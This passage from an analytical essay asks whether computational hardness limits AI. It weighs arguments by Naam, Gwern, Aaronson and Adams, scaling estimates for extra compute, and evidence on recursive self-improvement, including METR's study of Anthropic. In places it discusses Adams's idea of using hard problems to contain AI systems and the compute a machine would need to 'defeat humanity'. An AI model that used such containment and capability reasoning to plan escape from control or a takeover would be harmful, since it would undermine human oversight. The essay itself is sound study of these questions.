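Naam also cites Intel, where tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores design better processors, which then help to design the next ones. The doubling time stayed roughly constant, so Intel is a good example of a feedback loop that didn't accelerate. But a constant doubling time means exponential growth, which fits the square law only if Intel also kept putting more resources into each generation.

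*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a related argument about mathematics from Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft. He argues that because theorists have proved that some problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, people who can push back the boundary of hard problems will not run out of work, at least for now. Unsolved problems will certainly remain, but people may not be the best at solving them. Chess and Go, when generalized to boards of any size, are also formally very hard, yet programs beat every human on the standard boards. People and AI systems solved 17 of the 68 Erdős conjectures in Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark within two months of its announcement.

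Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, makes the most general case in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026). He points out that nobody can prove a theorem about the limits of "intelligence", because the word has no technical definition. Hardness has one that covers every possible program, including those nobody has thought of yet. Adams suggests using hard problems to contain AI systems, as cryptographers do with attackers, and expects AIs to run into many hard problems anyway.

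The proposal works best where a nearly correct answer is worthless. A key with one wrong bit doesn't decrypt a message, but a delivery route 0.1 percent longer than the shortest one is almost as good. Adams lists three hard problems: finding the shortest round trip, satisfying a logical formula and filling a bag with the most valuable items. He doesn't discuss approximate solutions, although programs routinely find excellent ones for the round-trip and bag problems. Neither problem would therefore seriously hinder an AI that needs to move goods around a country.

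NP-hardness alone isn't enough for security, since it concerns only the worst instances of a problem. In 1978, Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a cipher based on the NP-hard knapsack problem. Adi Shamir broke it a few years later with a polynomial-time method, because the instances the cipher used had a hidden structure that most instances lack. A problem meant to stop a clever AI has to be hard in nearly every instance the AI might face.

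*Complexity no Bar to AI* also quotes a reply by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. If P ≠ NP, the limit plausibly applies to brains as well as computers, so it doesn't determine which of them will do better. To defeat humanity, machines would only need imperfect heuristics that are better than ours, not polynomial-time solutions to every NP problem. Heuristics for the same NP-hard problem can differ a great deal, as the greedy method and Lin-Kernighan do on the travelling salesman problem. Aaronson's point removes a supposed guarantee of human superiority, but the size of a machine's lead would still have to be measured.

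### Testing the premises

*Complexity no Bar to AI* lays out the argument from hardness as a chain of premises:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes.
3. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger cases than the others.
4. Solving slightly larger cases brings only slightly greater rewards.
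5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.

If the five premises were true, each AI would change little, and supposedly all AIs together would change little too. Gwern considers each premise questionable or false.

Whether a task is hard depends on what the agent is allowed to do. A program that can only compare items in pairs needs about n × log n steps to sort n of them, but if the items are whole numbers in a limited range, a program that can use their values directly can sort them in time proportional to n. A robot that is bad at finding its way around a warehouse can follow barcodes on the floor. The delivery firm might persuade its customers to collect their parcels from four lockers, which would leave only three possible round trips to compare. The first premise fails for tasks that people can change in this way, but it still holds when someone else has set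 the problem and only an exact answer counts, as with a cipher.

The number of variables is also a poor guide to difficulty. Gwern cites a planning program that solved a satisfiability problem with almost 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds, without undoing a single choice. But a well-designed cipher with a key of only 128 bits can't practically be broken by trying every key. The premise that agents can solve hard tasks only at small sizes therefore holds for the cipher but not for many planning problems.

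Gwern disputes the claim that the best agent will be only slightly ahead, arguing that optimized code and specialized hardware can speed up a computation by several orders of magnitude, so an agent with that advantage might handle inputs twice or ten times as large. This is right for a method that takes n² steps, since a hundredfold speedup allows ten times the size. But if a route-planning method takes 2ⁿ steps for n stops and can handle 40 stops, handling 80 takes about a trillion times the compute. No ordinary constant-factor speedup is that large, so the claim Gwern disputes still holds for exact search with an exponential method, unless someone finds a better algorithm.

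Gwern argues that small advantages can bring large rewards. For example, an athlete can win by a fraction of a second, and a self-driving car with slightly faster reactions could push human drivers out of the market. He also argues that people differ very little in absolute terms. For instance, they can repeat between three and seven digits backwards. Yet such small differences greatly affect who becomes rich or does leading research.

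Most of these examples are contests. University places and top jobs go to the highest-ranked candidates, so a small difference can decide who gets one. People might not gain as much if everyone improved equally. Gwern's examples also leave out tasks with a threshold or poor data. A small improvement may bring no reward, rather than a small one, if the delivery firm still needs the same number of vans or if its map is wrong by more than the remaining gap.

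The claim about long-term consequences fails when gains multiply. Gwern suggests that success in many careers is the product of several qualities, such as motivation, intelligence and creativity. If a researcher's output is the product of five factors, it rises by 61 percent when each factor improves by 10 percent, but by only 10 percent if faster thinking improves just one of them. The claim holds better for the delivery firm, whose daily savings add up without multiplying.

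*Complexity no Bar to AI* claims that any one of its objections is enough to defeat the argument that complexity limits AI. That is correct if the argument is meant to prove that AI can't have large effects anywhere, but a single remaining obstacle can still put a particular task out of reach. For example, an attacker with a thousand times a rival's compute still can't try every 128-bit key, even if the message is worth billions.

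The essay also argues from animal brains that returns can diminish while consequences remain enormous. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as cats, which is a little under seven doublings. Each added neuron probably contributed less than the one before, yet humans have transformed the planet. A modest number of doublings can therefore accompany a huge change, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because human and cat brains also differ in structure and humans build on knowledge from earlier generations. Elephants have about 267 billion neurons, three times as many as humans, although Gwern attributes many of those to the demands of a large body.

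### What a thousand times the compute buys

A thousand times the compute is about ten doublings. The next table shows the effect of this increase on examples from earlier sections, with the hidden constants in the formulas set to 1.

| Task | Original compute | 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Loading a container, with time 1/ε² | within 10% of the best load | within 0.3% |
| Planning a route in the plane, with time 2^(1/ε) | within 10% of the shortest | within 5% |
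| Placing shops in 200 districts, none adjacent | at least 1/5 of the optimum | at least 1/4 |
| Keeping the best of many routes | 104.0 km from one run | 102.4 km from 1,000 runs |
| A checkable task with a 1% chance per attempt | 1% chance of success | over 99.99% |
| Trying every key of a cipher | a key of k bits | a key of k + 10 bits |
| Playing chess against the original program | 50% expected score | 98.5%, a lead of 730 Elo points |

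The extra compute divides the guaranteed error by about 32 for the container, but only by 2 for the route in the plane. These two rows and the row for shops give worst-case guarantees, so the actual solutions might not improve at all.

The chess figure comes from the historical average of 73 Elo points per doubling and would be much too high near perfect play. In Hippke's test of Stockfish 8, the last doubling gave only 14 points. If each of the next ten gave no more than that, the total lead would be at most 140 points, for an expected score of at most 69 percent.

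The value of being able to search ten more key bits depends on how close the attacker already was to finding the key. If trying all the keys would have taken 1,000 days, it now takes one day, and the attacker can read tomorrow's messages in time to act on them. For the 128-bit key in the last section, the search would still take about 10¹⁶ years.

No single row of the table applies to an AI that runs a company or does research, because those jobs contain many tasks that scale differently with extra compute. An estimate for such a job has to cover each important task and allow for the ones that extra compute doesn't speed up.

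### Faster thought, more copies and better methods

An AI with 1,000 times the compute might think faster, run as more copies, or find better methods. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster, a *speed superintelligence*. He distinguishes it from a large group of minds that together outperform people, and from a mind that thinks better rather than just faster.

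An AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person can do nearly three years' worth of human thinking in a day. It can complete long chains of reasoning in which each step depends on the previous one, but it still has to wait for the outside world. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes an estimate by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AIs already work at about ten times human speed. Patel estimates that an automated researcher, which can also work nights and weekends, could do roughly 50 times as much work per week as a human.

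Suppose a human researcher spends four days a week thinking and one day waiting for experiments. If thinking becomes 50 times as fast, the same work takes 1.08 days, so the researcher is less than five times as productive. Thinking 1,000 times as fast would bring the total only slightly closer to one day. To become more than five times as productive, the researcher needs faster experiments, or other projects to work on during the wait.

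More copies help most when there are many separate tasks. Gwern points out that a human Go champion takes at least 15 years to train and comes from a pool of millions of children, whereas anyone with the program can copy AlphaZero to another computer. A thousand copies of a good route planner could serve a thousand depots, even if none of them found better routes than the original. This is a strong objection to the inference that if each AI matters little on its own, all of them together must matter little too.

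Copies of an AI working on the same problem may duplicate effort. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that loss and repetition increase as developers add more compute and AI agents to one problem. Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may be little better than one at noticing a false assumption.

A developer can also let each copy reason for longer. In an essay that Forethought published in February 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in reasoning improves a model about as much as a fivefold increase in training compute. By this rule, 1,000 times the reasoning is equivalent to about 125 times the training compute.

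The developer pays for training once but pays for reasoning every time someone uses the model. A task that costs 10 cents with ordinary reasoning costs $100 with 1,000 times as much. Ord therefore expects that the first AI systems able to do a person's job might cost more than that person's wages. He also expects fewer of them. He cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a model can then run millions of copies. With 1,000 times the reasoning per task, chips that could have run a million copies can run only a thousand.

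Long reasoning can be reserved for difficult tasks, whereas extra training that involves a larger model makes every later use more expensive. Ord expects long reasoning to help most with tasks whose answers are easy to check and tasks that take people a long time. He notes that many of the techniques available in early 2025 stopped improving results beyond a certain amount of reasoning. Past that point, the rule of thumb no longer applies and money spent on further reasoning is wasted.

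A better method can help more than any of these uses of compute. In the comparison of optimization solvers, new algorithms helped far more than a twelvefold increase in running time. All the curves in the table above assume a fixed method, so they may greatly understate what an AI could achieve by using its compute to look for better algorithms. How often such searches succeed is much harder to predict than how a known algorithm scales.

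### When AI improves AI

The same distinction between compute and methods matters for AI research. In Naam's example, intelligence stops rising at 4 because each AI designs its successor from scratch with a fixed amount of time and hardware. The next table shows what happens if we change either assumption but keep the square law.

| AI | From scratch, fixed compute | Building on earlier work, fixed compute | From scratch, compute doubling each generation |
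|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Second | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Third | 3.4 | 5.1 | 8 |
| Fourth | 3.7 | 6.8 | 16 |
| Fifth | 3.8 | 8.6 | 32 |

If each AI builds on earlier work, the second one has the original four units plus eight new ones, for a total of 12 and an intelligence of √12, or about 3.5. Intelligence then rises by almost 2 in every later generation, without limit but also without accelerating. If compute doubles each generation, intelligence doubles too, but designing the fifth AI takes 16 times the compute the human team used.

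Gwern is therefore right that Naam's ceiling depends on fixed resources, but under the square law an AI still can't keep accelerating its own progress on fixed hardware, as Naam argues.

The square law is only a guess, so we need a more general condition. *the ai explosion might never happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which better software lets the same chips do more research. If the returns to research exceed a threshold, each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the last, even without new chips. Otherwise, each takes longer. The acceleration eventually ends because the returns fall.

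Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months, and each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling takes 1.4 times as much research as the one before, the second takes 8.4 months and the third 5.9. If each takes twice as much, every doubling takes 12 months. Under the square law, each takes four times as much, so the second takes 24 months and the third 48.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, uses the term *self-sustaining acceleration* for progress that AI systems can accelerate without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. For each model it considers, the paper derives the condition for this acceleration from *elasticities*, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. AI research can be fully automated without meeting this condition.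 Under the square law, for example, AIs do all the research, yet each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

These calculations also assume that research needs only thinking. AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and twice as many researchers sharing the same chips can each run only half as many experiments. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* accounts for this limit by holding the compute for experiments constant while AI research labour grows.

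In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam estimated that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be about 5 to 10 times as strong as it was to sustain itself. His evidence includes OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help 86 percent of the time. Naam estimates that they succeeded 80 percent of the time on research tasks of roughly 15 minutes, compared with tasks of about four hours on a coding benchmark. He acknowledges that the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable.

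If a project consists of ten tasks in a row and an AI completes each one 80 percent of the time, it completes the whole project only 11 percent of the time. But if a reliable checker catches every failure and the AI gets three independent attempts at each task, it completes the project 92 percent of the time. Being limited to short tasks is therefore a serious obstacle to fully automated research, but a much smaller one for the parts of research where AIs can check their results.

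Noahpinion summarizes further arguments on both sides. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models improved very quickly because they could practise on problems with checkable answers. Both can be right, because ideas can get harder to find while AIs get better at finding them, and the pace of AI progress depends on which happens faster.

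Newer evidence came on 5 November from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, whose researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considers that figure very uncertain.

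METR lists several weaknesses in its estimate. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions by saying the details could help others go faster.

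In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate for some tasks, the company could have sped up much less. If AI makes 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the work as a whole goes only about twice as fast.

Extra compute for experiments or for running AI assistants may also have contributed. METR's finding about training compute does not by itself rule this out. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, mentions critics who think that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing faster than its models' capabilities.

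Even a confirmed doubling in the pace of progress would not show whether that progress can sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how strongly AI improvements feed back into research with how quickly research gets harder. In its model, more productive research can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying, and self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible. Several companies that share their improvements can form a self-amplifying system even if none of them would be one alone.

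A laboratory could test for self-sustaining acceleration by keeping its staff and chips fixed and timing each doubling of its software's efficiency. If each doubling took less time than the last, better AI would be the likely cause. A laboratory that keeps hiring people and buying chips can't run this test on its ordinary records without first estimating how much of each gain came from those additions.
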